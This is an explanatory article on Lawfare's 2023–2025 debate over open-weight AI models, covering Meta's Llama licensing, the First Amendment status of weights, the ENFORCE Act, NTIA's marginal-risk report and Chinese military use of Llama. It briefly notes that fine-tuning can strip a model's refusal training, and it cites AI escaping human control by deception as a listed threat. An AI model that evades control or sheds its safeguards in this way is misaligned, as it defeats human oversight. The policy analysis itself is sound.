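# Lawfare's debate on open-weight AI models and national security, 2023–2025

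## What open weights are, and the dispute over Meta's Llama

Lawfare is a US website on law and national security, published by the Lawfare Institute in cooperation with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It carries signed essays and several podcasts. Between 2023 and 2025, its writers and guests disagreed over whether companies should be free to publish their AI models for anyone to download, and whether the US government could or should stop them. Each spoke for themselves, not for the site.

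The dispute is over a file of *weights*, the numbers that make up most of a language model like the one behind ChatGPT. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. The largest version of Meta's first Llama had 65 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model or *fine-tune* it, which means training it a little further so that the weights shift to suit a new task. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma 2024) gives the hypothetical example of an engineer who retrains a general-purpose model only on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics until it writes in that style.

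With a *closed* model, the developer keeps the weights, and customers send their requests to its servers. OpenAI has long sold ChatGPT this way. Customers can fine-tune OpenAI's models, but only through its interface, using data that they upload and that meets its content rules. An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. After downloading them, users can do this without the developer's involvement. This appeals to hospitals that want to keep patient records on site, but it worries officials concerned about weapons.

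### A leak, a letter and a license

Meta, the owner of Facebook, at first restricted access to Llama. It announced the model (then spelled LLaMA) on February 24, 2023, presenting it as a way to help researchers who lacked the computing power to train one themselves. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta promised access "on a case-by-case basis" to people in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories, under a license that ruled out commercial use. It gave preventing misuse as one reason for these limits.

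The arrangement lasted only days. Someone put the full model on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and on March 8 *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023) reported that a leak to the message board 4chan had intensified the argument over open and closed research. Meta said it would keep its open research practices. Outsiders got to work at once, and according to Schneier on Security's *Open-Source LLMs*, they soon had models small enough to build and run on a laptop.

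On June 6 two senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. Their letter (US Senate, 2023) focused more on Meta's lack of forethought than on the leak itself. They wrote that Meta should have known copies would spread, yet had published little about possible abuse beyond some measurements of bias. They reported that LLaMA wrote a note asking for money while posing as someone's son, which ChatGPT refused to write. They gave Zuckerberg nine days to answer nine questions, including whether Meta had considered offering the model as a service instead of a download, and whether it had any policy on when a model is too capable to publish.

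The two senators granted that outsiders with the full model can do research that closed systems do not readily permit, and that a few firms controlling AI could stifle competition. They had little evidence of actual harm from LLaMA: some automated Tinder conversations, and a Stanford chatbot that its makers took down after it gave false and troubling answers. They also listed malware and fraud that people had produced with ChatGPT, a closed product. Their comparison of the two models was imperfect because ChatGPT was a finished product and LLaMA was a raw foundation model for others to adapt. It showed that Meta had shipped LLaMA with few safeguards, but not how well safeguards on an open model would hold. The letter's better argument is about future abuse: a company that discovers abuse of a closed model can change the model, but nobody can change the copies of an open one.

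Defenders of open source saw the letter as pressure. In R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer called the letter a "nasty gram" and spoke of a politics of intimidation. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment but told staff that Meta remained committed to open science.

On July 18, six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 with its weights, free for research and most commercial use. "And we believe it's safer," Meta (2023) wrote of the open approach, because a generation of developers could stress-test the models and fix the problems they found. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, made a different argument in Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023). He said the Llama models were "much, much dumber" than artificial general intelligence, and that tests on nuclear, biological and chemical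 topics had found only "very marginal" issues. The argument that many people can inspect the models may still hold as they improve, but Clegg's depends on the models staying weak. Clegg did accept that some models should stay closed, and Meta (2024) later told NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, that it was "not dogmatic" and had at times withheld tools it considered too risky.

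Llama 2 was free, but with conditions. Fortune (2023) reported that a clause required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. The license text on Meta's download page also barred licensees from using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model. A separate policy listed forbidden uses, though Axios doubted that Meta could enforce it once the model was running on users' own devices.

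Lawfare's contributors seem to have mentioned this only in passing in 2023. *AI Leaders Bring Washington a Bag of Promises* (Baker, 2023) lists "Meta's unusual open-source AI strategy" among the many topics of that week's *Cyberlaw Podcast*. The notes to an earlier episode on Lawfare describe building on other people's public models as a "surprisingly successful fast-follower strategy" and raise the question of whether such models would stay available as competition increased.

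### Three security concerns

*Ben Brooks on the Rise of Open Source AI* (Frazier, Brooks and Patja, 2025), a podcast published on Lawfare two years later, gives a fuller account of the period. In it, the host, Kevin Frazier, asks Ben Brooks to look back. Brooks had a stake in the matter because he had led public policy at Stability AI, which published the image generator Stable Diffusion. He thinks the release of Llama was "predominantly a very good thing", because the alternative was a transformative technology behind the paywalls of three or four Bay Area companies. He also says the alarm began before Llama, when Stable Diffusion first came out and members of Congress asked the national security adviser to use export controls against its distribution.

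Later accounts simplify the dispute somewhat. The two senators were writing about a model that Meta had tried to restrict, and the free release came afterwards, but Brooks describes them as objecting to a company's choice to give away an expensive model. Their letter is about fraud, harassment, malware and privacy, and does not mention China. It therefore does not support Frazier's recollection of the early quarrel as a loyalty test, in which people who favored open source were accused of helping America's adversaries. Chinese military use of Llama became an issue only in late 2024.

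Brooks is more useful on why security officials worried at all. Their main fear, as he describes it, was that a model would help someone make a weapon of mass destruction or mount a cyberattack on a massive scale, and public weights make three things more likely:

- Misuse that the developer cannot see. Someone builds the model into an application of their own, and the developer has very little view of it and very little control.
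- Modification. Someone fine-tunes the model or connects it to other tools, and brings out unsafe capabilities that it did not show on the day of release. The same methods can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.
- A mishap. The model turns out to have an ability that nobody knew about at release, and by then millions of people may have the file.

Closed models share the first two problems to a degree. People misuse them too, as the senators' own examples show, but the developer can monitor use and cut off an account. Closed models don't really have the third problem. Meta does have a form of recall on paper. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets Meta terminate the license of anyone who breaches the terms, and that person must then delete the model. This works on people who accepted the license, whom Meta can find, and who care about a lawsuit. The people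 in the security officials' scenarios meet none of these conditions.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) concluded from concerns like these that the risks of releasing some highly capable future models could outweigh the benefits. In those cases, they thought developers should seek the benefits of openness by other means. Brooks accepts that the risks exist but wants restrictions on models to be a last resort.

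### Is Llama open source?

Zuckerberg made his fullest case for openness in July 2024, in a statement released with a new Llama model. He compared open models to Linux, an operating system whose code anyone may read and change. Linux overtook the proprietary versions of Unix and now runs most of the world's web servers and phones. Zuckerberg expected open models to overtake closed ones in the same way, and to be safer.

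In October 2024 Lawfare published a long examination of that analogy by an electrical engineer, Parth Nobel, and two law professors, Alan Rozenshtein and Chinmayi Sharma. Rozenshtein is also Lawfare's research director. Nobel and colleagues do not accept that Llama is open source, and propose "open-access AI" for models that come with their weights but without their training data. Their yardstick is the Open Source Definition, a list of conditions that the Open Source Initiative maintains. The Llama 3.2 license meets several of them, since users may redistribute the model and works they derive from it. It fails four:

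| Clause of the definition | Where the Llama 3.2 license falls short |
|---|---|
| 2: source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes | Meta withholds the training data |
| 5: the same terms for everyone | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users have no automatic right to use it |
| 6: no limits on purpose | Meta lists forbidden uses |
| 10: the same terms whatever the technology or product | Terms change when Llama comes inside a finished product |

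Nobel and colleagues slightly overstate the effect of the 700-million-user clause when they call it a prohibition and say it gives Meta a "chokehold" on viable competitors. The license requires a company above the limit to ask Meta for permission, which Meta may grant or refuse as it pleases. Users are counted only once, for the month before a version's release, so a start-up that passes 700 million users later keeps its rights to that version. The clause is aimed at companies that were already giants. The license fails Clause 6 because it forbids harmful uses, which no license can do and still satisfy the definition. Meta had cited the same list of forbidden uses to NTIA as proof of responsible openness.

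The three authors note that Meta could fix most of these faults by redrafting. It has since done so at least once. Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, reports that in August 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a home computer, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license with no user limit and no list of prohibited uses.

Most of the essay's argument rests on clause 2. Open-source programmers improve a project in two ways. They send changes back to the original (a *pull request*), as Intel and AMD do when they make Linux work with their chips, or they copy the whole project and develop it separately (a *fork*), as Apple did with the open-source code beneath macOS. Nobel and colleagues argue that open weights permit neither. Training compresses the data into weights and discards information, so nobody can recover the data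 from the weights, just as nobody can work out an exact recipe from a cake. Outsiders can adjust the existing weights, but they would need the data to retrain the model from scratch or change its basic design. Nobel and colleagues conclude that no engineer outside Meta could have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3.

That seems right about Llama 3 but too strong as a general rule. A rival with its own data does not need Meta's, and it can learn a lot from a working model. The Llama 3.2 license even lets licensees train other models on Llama's outputs, which Llama 2's license forbade, as long as the name of any model they distribute begins with "Llama". Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma themselves warn in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026) that adversaries can use openness to save years and billions of dollars in building rival systems, which is hard to reconcile with the view that weights are good only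 for tinkering.

### Innovation, safety and competition

The 2024 essay is fairly favorable to Zuckerberg's position on innovation. Companies such as Goldman Sachs, AT&T and DoorDash were already using Llama, and developers could build on it without depending on OpenAI's prices and rules. However, only Meta can fix a flaw in the original design or data. Users who find one can work around it or ask Meta for help, much as they would with a closed model.

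Nobel and colleagues are less persuaded by Zuckerberg's claim that open models are safer than closed ones. They point out that he could have argued merely that the benefits of open models outweigh any added risk. They accept that many more people can probe an open model and that its maker cannot suppress what they find. But without the training data, outsiders cannot determine why a model behaves as it does. If a model overuses the word "delve", for example, they can guess that this comes from formal Nigerian English in the training set, but they cannot check. Nobel and colleagues consider misuse the bigger danger, and it gets easier once the weights are public.

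They suggest that because it is hard to innovate on a model without its data, Meta's withholding of the data "may lower the risk of model misuse" compared with a fully open release. Even hedged, this claim does not fit their own examples. In each one, whether sexual deepfakes, child abuse material or help with bioweapons, the danger is that a bad actor gets past an existing model's safeguards. That takes some fine-tuning, for which they say the weights are sufficient. Seger and colleagues likewise treat fine-tuning as enough both to disable safeguards and to add dangerous capabilities. Missing data would hinder someone training a new and larger model from scratch, but that also takes a great deal of computing power, and the essay's examples are of lone criminals. On balance, withholding the data probably hinders defenders more than attackers, because testers need it to find out why a model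 misbehaves.

They expect open weights to help small firms compete, because those firms can build on a model they could never afford to train. But Meta still controls the next model. As a precedent, they cite Chromium, the open-source browser project through which Google shapes the web even for people who use Microsoft's Edge.

Later events support them on this point. They had called it "bold but plausible" that future Llamas would lead the industry. By July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta still released a model with 816 billion parameters in October 2026, announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) agrees that no other American open model comes close, but places it behind the best Chinese ones. Kitson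 reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) that the more advanced Muse Wonder remains proprietary. Meta alone made that choice, whereas no single company could have closed the next version of Linux.

### Openness by component

The three authors have since dropped the idea that a model is either open or closed. In a 2026 *Wisconsin Law Review* article, Nobel and colleagues split an AI system into eight components, each of which can be more or less open: computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), operational controls and records, the application layer, and the people who do the work. They weigh how each component's openness affects safety, innovation, democratic control and national security, and find that it often helps one and hurts another.

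They argue that treating openness as all or nothing makes a ban an obvious proposal, whereas no government ever came close to banning open-source software as a whole. Their example is California's S.B. 1047, vetoed in 2024, which would have imposed safety duties that developers could not meet after giving up control of the weights. They also fault NTIA's 2024 report for focusing almost entirely on weights.

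Brooks would side with NTIA on this point. He told Frazier that, for governments, the most important question is whether the weights are public. He appears to be right about security, since a company that published its weights and kept the other seven components secret would still raise all three of his concerns. Distinguishing all eight components helps more with the questions that the 2024 essay handled best, such as who can build the next model and who can find out why the present one goes wrong.

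## From the 2023 executive order to the NTIA report of July 2024

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on October 30, 2023. It did not restrict open weights. In section 4.6, Biden told the Commerce Secretary to consult companies, academics and civil society about powerful models "for which the model weights are widely available", and to report back on their risks and benefits with policy recommendations. NTIA did this work. It asked for public comments in February 2024, received 332, and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that July.

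The consultation covered only *dual-use foundation models*. Under the order's definition, a model counts if:

- its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw material, for instance by predicting the next word, without people labeling it);
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters;
- it works across a wide range of contexts; and
- it shows, or "could be easily modified to exhibit", strong performance at tasks that seriously threaten security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

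The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses, which makes sense for open weights because users can remove the safeguards. The size requirement is harder to defend. NTIA pointed out that a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks, yet only the Llama 2 model was large enough to meet the definition.

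### Are weights speech?

During the consultation, press reports suggested that Commerce was considering export controls on some AI systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, led a joint comment warning NTIA that such controls might violate the First Amendment and "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". They relied on cases in which courts had treated computer source code as protected speech.

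Rozenshtein (2024) answered them in Lawfare on April 4 with *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He began with the case of Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley in the 1990s, when the State Department restricted exports of encryption. Bernstein wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle, but the department refused permission for both the source code (the text that programmers write) and an academic paper describing the method. Bernstein sued, and the district court held that the First Amendment protected both, and even protected object code, the ones and zeros into which a computer translates source code before running it.

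The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also sided with Bernstein, but only on source code. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and that code does not lose its protection just because a computer can run it. The opinion never became binding because the court withdrew it to rehear the case before more judges. The State Department then settled and let Bernstein post Snuffle.

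Other courts took up the reasoning anyway. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), also about encryption exports, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit applied the First Amendment to source code that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It still upheld an order against distributing the code, because the order targeted what the program did and affected speech only incidentally.

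Rozenshtein reads these cases more narrowly than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. He argues that code is speech only when people use it to communicate and its expressive role outweighs its practical one. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr: the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand someone the padlock, but if that made padlocks speech, everything would be speech.

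Rozenshtein argues that weights clearly do not qualify as protected speech, because people use them to run a model and nobody can read them. To show this, he prints the source code for a toy model next to its weights. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer could not say what the weights mean. The same would be true of a trained model, which would have billions more of them. He compares weights to object code, which courts have avoided treating as protected since the first Bernstein ruling. He also considers the reply that weights are scientific data, as unreadable as raw seismograph output but still worth protecting. He answers that people mainly use weights to run a model, not to describe anything.

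Rozenshtein concedes some exceptions. The government could not ban a video game, even though the game's object code is not itself speech, and a limit on weights might likewise violate the rights of people who want to use a model. He doubts this would matter often, because most people use ChatGPT and its rivals through a company's servers. The First Amendment would also apply if someone published weights to protest AI regulation, but the government would still win if it had an important reason unrelated to the message and restricted no more speech than necessary. He says he generally supports open models and thinks government and industry should encourage them. He disputes only the claim that the Constitution presumptively protects their distribution.

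The video game example is a bigger problem for his argument than he admits. A film file is also an unreadable list of numbers, and it is protected because of what people see when they play it. Protection for weights therefore depends largely on whether a model's output is speech, and his opponents base their arguments on that output. Another Lawfare essay relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a July 2024 Supreme Court case about how social media companies select and rank posts, to argue that laws on language models regulate pure speech and should face strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, adds that Americans have a right to receive ideas regardless of their source, and that AI companies make protected editorial choices when they pick training data and set guardrails. Both points help a company fighting a law on what its model may output. They help less against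 a ban on publishing weights, because a company that keeps its model on its own servers still makes those choices, and the public can still read the outputs.

*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, published in Lawfare in June 2024, had already rejected the argument from outputs. It discusses S.B. 1047, the California safety bill, though its writers disagreed on whether the bill was good policy. The article sides with Rozenshtein on weights and adds that no human writes them. On outputs, it argues that developers build a model to be able to say nearly anything, including things that neither developer nor user knows or believes. ChatGPT can describe how the western corn rootworm mates, which OpenAI's engineers almost certainly can't. The article therefore classes AI systems as tools for expression, which get some protection but less than speech itself. On this view,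 a law that stopped AI systems from criticizing the government would be unconstitutional, but S.B. 1047 would survive, even though it would have blocked some open releases, because it targeted dangerous capabilities and not ideas. The article compares the bill to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is constitutional even if it temporarily keeps protesters from burning effigies.

This seems the stronger position on weights, though it does not make every restriction legally safe. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think the First Amendment probably does not cover weights, but they class limits on open release as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. Courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishment after publication.

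No court appears to have decided whether weights are speech, and Trevino and Nikolich (2026) were still exploring the question in *Securing the Weights* in April 2026. The nearest ruling came in February 2026, when the Third Circuit ruled against Defense Distributed, a company that wants to share designs for 3D-printed firearms. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the judges accepted that code can be protected speech but found that the company had not presented enough facts to show that its code was expressive. A company that published only weights would probably also struggle to show that they were expressive.

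### The ENFORCE Act

In May 2024 Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill to bring AI models under export controls. McCaul says in the committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, could block sales of advanced chips to China but lacked clear authority over AI systems. He told colleagues that the bill would let BIS control closed systems without "affecting open-source models". The committee approved the bill 43–3 on May 22.

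Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, described the bill very differently. In *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, a Lawfare essay about the Chinese company DeepSeek, Ball (2025) wrote that the bill would have given Commerce "the authority to ban frontier open-weight models from release" and that it nearly got into the annual defense bill.

The text that McCaul introduced supports Ball. U.S. Congress' *ENFORCE Act* (2024) defines an AI system to include its weights and does not distinguish between open and closed systems. Its list of dangers closely follows the executive order's, but the act sets no minimum size and covers models that someone could "foreseeably" modify to be dangerous, where the order had said "easily". This definition was temporary, and within a year Commerce would have had to write its own, with very few limits on what it could include. The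 president could then have required a license to export any covered system.

Putting weights online makes them available abroad, which counts as exporting them. Existing rules exempt published software, but only if anyone may pass it on without restriction. The ACLU (2024) and three other groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned the committee that this exemption might not cover models released with limits on their use, such as Llama. They said the bill could let Commerce "effectively ban online publication" of AI systems, and asked Congress to clarify that the exemption covers open ones. The bill's wording suggests an even wider power, because the president could have required licenses for items "not subject to control" under existing export law, which could include published software that qualifies for the exemption.

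McCaul's statement works better as a prediction. The House Foreign Affairs Committee stressed in a summary that the bill gave BIS a power but did not require BIS to use it. Supporters made the same point in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China* and described the power as covering exports to "foreign entities of concern", though the licensing clause has no such limit. Even if BIS never used the power, it might deter developers. Tobias Mann of The Register, quoted in Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*, thought they might be afraid to post a model online in case a Chinese national downloaded it.

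"Ban" slightly overstates a power to require licenses, but refusing a license to post a file online has much the same effect. All this applies to the bill as introduced. LegiScan's *US HB8315* shows that the committee amended it before the vote, and it never became law.

The four groups also complained that they knew of no evidence, beyond speculation, that AI appreciably increased the dangers the bill listed. NTIA was working on that comparison at the time.

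### Marginal risk

NTIA did not ask whether open models are dangerous. It asked how much danger open weights add to what closed models and other technology already pose, and called this *marginal risk*. A risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

- It is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are not.
- It is greater than the risk from existing technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to meet the order's definition.
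- It comes from future open models, over and above those already released. This matters mainly for policies that would restrict release.

NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits. Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and many others endorsed the method, and the notes to NTIA's *Background* chapter quote their endorsements. NTIA also cautioned that the existence of unsafe closed models does not make it wise to release an equally unsafe open one.

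NTIA applied this method, for example, to sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open models make these images easier to produce than closed ones do, because users can fine-tune an open model on a set of pictures, while the developer of a closed model can block the requests. Still, someone used a closed model to make the fake images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024. The change from older technology is large, because a realistic fake used to take a lot of time and considerable skill with photo-editing software. NTIA concluded that open models add marginal risk both here and for images of child sexual abuse.

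This was NTIA's firmest finding of harm, but it does not quite meet the agency's own conditions. The main evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator with 860 million parameters, far below the order's threshold. NTIA acknowledged that it was extrapolating from smaller models. If a small model already poses the risk, large models do not add it. Restricting future releases would also leave Stable Diffusion in circulation, so limits on dual-use foundation models would do little to prevent this harm.

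NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with weapons than someone could already find on the internet, and that a would-be attacker would still need materials, equipment and expertise. It thought future models might be different, especially if they had specialist training data or were much better at multi-step reasoning. It called the added risk of cyberattacks unclear, and expected the biggest near-term effect to be on phishing and similar scams.

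### The wider balance

NTIA weighed other risks and benefits in four areas:

| Area | Main risks | Main benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety | Help with weapons and cyberattacks | Cyber defense, outside safety research and audits |
| Geopolitics | Rival countries use US models for military work and get around limits on chips | Other countries build on US models, and ties with allies improve |
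| Society | Sexual images, political deepfakes, disinformation, bias | Public-interest research, creative work, testing for bias |
| Competition and research | An appearance of competition while a few firms keep most of the computing power | Cheaper entry for small firms and academics |

The evidence on geopolitics was mixed. OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted hackers linked to foreign governments who were using ChatGPT, and that keeping the model closed had helped it do so. NTIA accepted this but also inferred from it that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available. It did not know how much US open models helped those countries compared with their own research.

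Open models let more people produce disinformation, but some researchers told NTIA that campaigns depend on getting people to see it, which had always been harder than producing it. NTIA declined to say whether the benefits or the risks of open models were larger, either overall or within each area.

NTIA then compared three policies. The government could restrict weights, for example by banning some releases, controlling exports or requiring staged releases. That might keep dangerous models from terrorists and rival states, but it would slow safety research, might push talent abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. The government could instead accept openness or promote it with subsidies and purchasing rules. This would put the least burden on developers, but it would leave officials less able to spot new dangers or respond to them. NTIA chose a middle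 course of monitoring the models and building the capacity to act, though it warned that this would be expensive and could burden small companies.

In its July 2024 report, NTIA recommended no restrictions on open-weight models "at this time". It found that the evidence did not establish either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It also argued that a ban would make it harder to collect better evidence.

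### From evidence to action

NTIA proposed a cycle of monitoring and response. Government officials would first collect evidence by supporting research and by encouraging, or if necessary requiring, audits of leading models, including closed ones. For each risk, they would keep a list of indicators, each with a threshold, and a list of possible responses. They would then compare the evidence with the thresholds and intervene if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits.

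An appendix uses a grid to show how this might work for a weapon. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to build it with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a specialized master's degree could build it with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either certain models or the materials. If only someone with a doctorate could build it and the sale of the materials was lightly regulated, the suggested response is to do nothing. If an average person could build it and the materials were already heavily regulated, the only option left is to restrict models. NTIA offered these as illustrations, not as proposed thresholds.

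The grid reflects a view found throughout the report, that controlling weights is often not the best way to reduce a risk. NTIA also mentions better spam filters, content moderation and help for victims. It says little about the legal basis for controlling weights, but suggests that existing law might be enough and names the Export Administration Act, which Congress had already repealed and replaced.

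### If the evidence comes too late

One objection to waiting for evidence is that nobody can recall released weights once the evidence arrives. NTIA agreed that a release "cannot feasibly be reversed", and conceded that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a model with the dangerous ability had been released.

NTIA proposed monitoring closed models, which were the most capable and which it expected open models to match "within months or years". By testing closed models, officials could spot a dangerous ability before anyone released an open model that had it. NTIA called the gap between closed and open models the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to keep measuring it.

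This is a reasonable answer if the runway is longer than the time the government needs to act. A few months might be enough to test a model and debate the results, but hardly enough to write a regulation and defend it in court. The plan also assumes that a dangerous ability will appear first in a model that US officials can test. It gives much less warning if a foreign developer publishes the weights of a model that is ahead in some dangerous field, and an American restriction would not stop that developer. Officials also need to agree in advance on thresholds for what counts as dangerous, or they will spend the runway setting them.

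NTIA set no thresholds and admitted that the government still lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, about six months after the report came out.

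## China, DeepSeek and the calls for restriction, November 2024 to May 2025

For most of 2023 and 2024, people who wanted limits on open weights worried mainly about terrorists, fraudsters and other criminals, but by the spring of 2025 they worried mostly about China. Ben Brooks, the former Stability AI policy chief, said on the podcast by Frazier and colleagues that the talk in national security circles had become "China, China, China" since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January. The change began a little before R1, with a much weaker model.

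### ChatBIT

The public learned of that model, a military chatbot called ChatBIT, from Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters story of November 1. Six Chinese researchers had built it on Meta's Llama. Two of them worked at the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body.

In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and four colleagues (2024) wanted help with open-source intelligence. The term means intelligence from public sources and is unrelated to open-source software. They thought existing models made things up too often. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. They then compared the result, ChatBIT, with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot built on the same Llama model. ChatBIT scored 2.39 points higher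 on the BLEU measure and 1.59 to 3.21 points higher on three versions of the ROUGE measure. They concluded that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information on military subjects.

Those scores can't support that conclusion. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and short phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer, so a false answer can score well if it uses the right vocabulary. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes an example from the paper in which ChatBIT gave a correct description of the US Army Research Laboratory's work and Vicuna did not. But a model trained on military dialogue ought to beat a general one on military questions. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the researchers did not say whether it had entered service.

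Accounts also differ on which Llama model ChatBIT was built on. Reuters reported that it was Llama 2, but the name "LLaMA-13B" fits the first version, which Meta restricted and someone leaked. If that is right, Meta had never offered the underlying model to the general public, so ChatBIT is an awkward example of the dangers of free release.

Cheung found other military work using Llama. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state defense conglomerate, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar. In a simulation, this raised the system's reward score by about 25–31 percent. In *Artificial Eyes*, Haver (2025) later judged that China's military and defense industry had "very likely" used both open and proprietary models, some of them foreign, to develop intelligence tools.

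People drew opposite lessons from ChatBIT. Cheung called Meta's ban on military use a "paper tiger" and wanted stronger oversight. Michael McCaul argued that the ENFORCE Act, his bill to bring AI models under export controls, would "keep American AI out of China's hands". Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, which quotes him, argues instead that restricting American open models would give China much of the world market, because China already had models as good as some American ones. Meta's Joelle Pineau called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of words and word fragments in ordinary training data.

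Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024) takes a position in between. It treats Llama 13B as no great loss, because DeepSeek's V2.5 already rivaled a far larger Llama. The danger was that Meta would keep releasing better models until one of them let China "leap-frog to the state of the art overnight". (The same piece describes ChatBIT as already "deployed", which goes beyond what Reuters could establish.)

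This is the better argument for restriction. ChatBIT itself hardly shows a marginal risk under NTIA's test, since by late 2024 Chinese researchers could have started from a stronger Chinese model. A future Llama might have posed one, but only if Meta's open models stayed well ahead of anything China could build, which was much harder to assume less than three months later.

### An export rule that spared open weights

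In its last week, the Biden administration put export controls on model weights but exempted open ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would require a license to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. BIS would presume against granting a license, except for exports to 18 close partners such as Japan and the United Kingdom. Published weights would need no license, and users could fine-tune them within set limits without bringing them under the rule.

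BIS gave several reasons. It knew of no open model above the threshold, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now". It mentioned small groups that research safety and small firms that build translation tools. It cited NTIA's report and repeated NTIA's promise to keep watching.

The rule controlled weights that companies kept private and left alone those that anyone could download, because BIS was trying to stop theft and diversion. It also exempted closed models weaker than a freely available one, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal them. A strong open model from any country could therefore loosen the controls on American closed models.

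Companies never had to comply with the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before the main deadline, the Trump administration announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. A year later, the administration had still not completed the rescission. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and had withdrawn it by mid-March. BIS had earlier described this rulemaking as rescinding parts of the January 2025 framework.

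In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* that the 2025 rule "remains legally in effect". An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog treats the rule as rescinded, which seems accurate in practice but not legally.

### What R1 showed about chips

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, with its weights and a detailed technical paper but without its training data. A week later Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost 17 percent of its market value in a day. Commentators asked whether American export controls on chips had failed.

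Dean Ball, who joined the White House staff later that year, answered with "a decisive no" in Lawfare on January 28. He acknowledged that R1 was the first model to publicly match or come close to o1, OpenAI's leading "reasoning" model, on tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and programming. R1 cost users about a twenty-seventh as much as o1, and DeepSeek also published smaller versions that could run on a good laptop.

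Ball thought the method behind such models was fairly simple. A developer takes an existing language model, sets it hard problems in mathematics, science or programming, and rewards it for correct answers. The model writes out its working before it answers. Given enough time, it starts to check that working and correct its own mistakes without being programmed to. OpenAI had not published its method, but DeepSeek found a similar one. Ball argued that governments can limit the supply of chips but cannot control discoveries.

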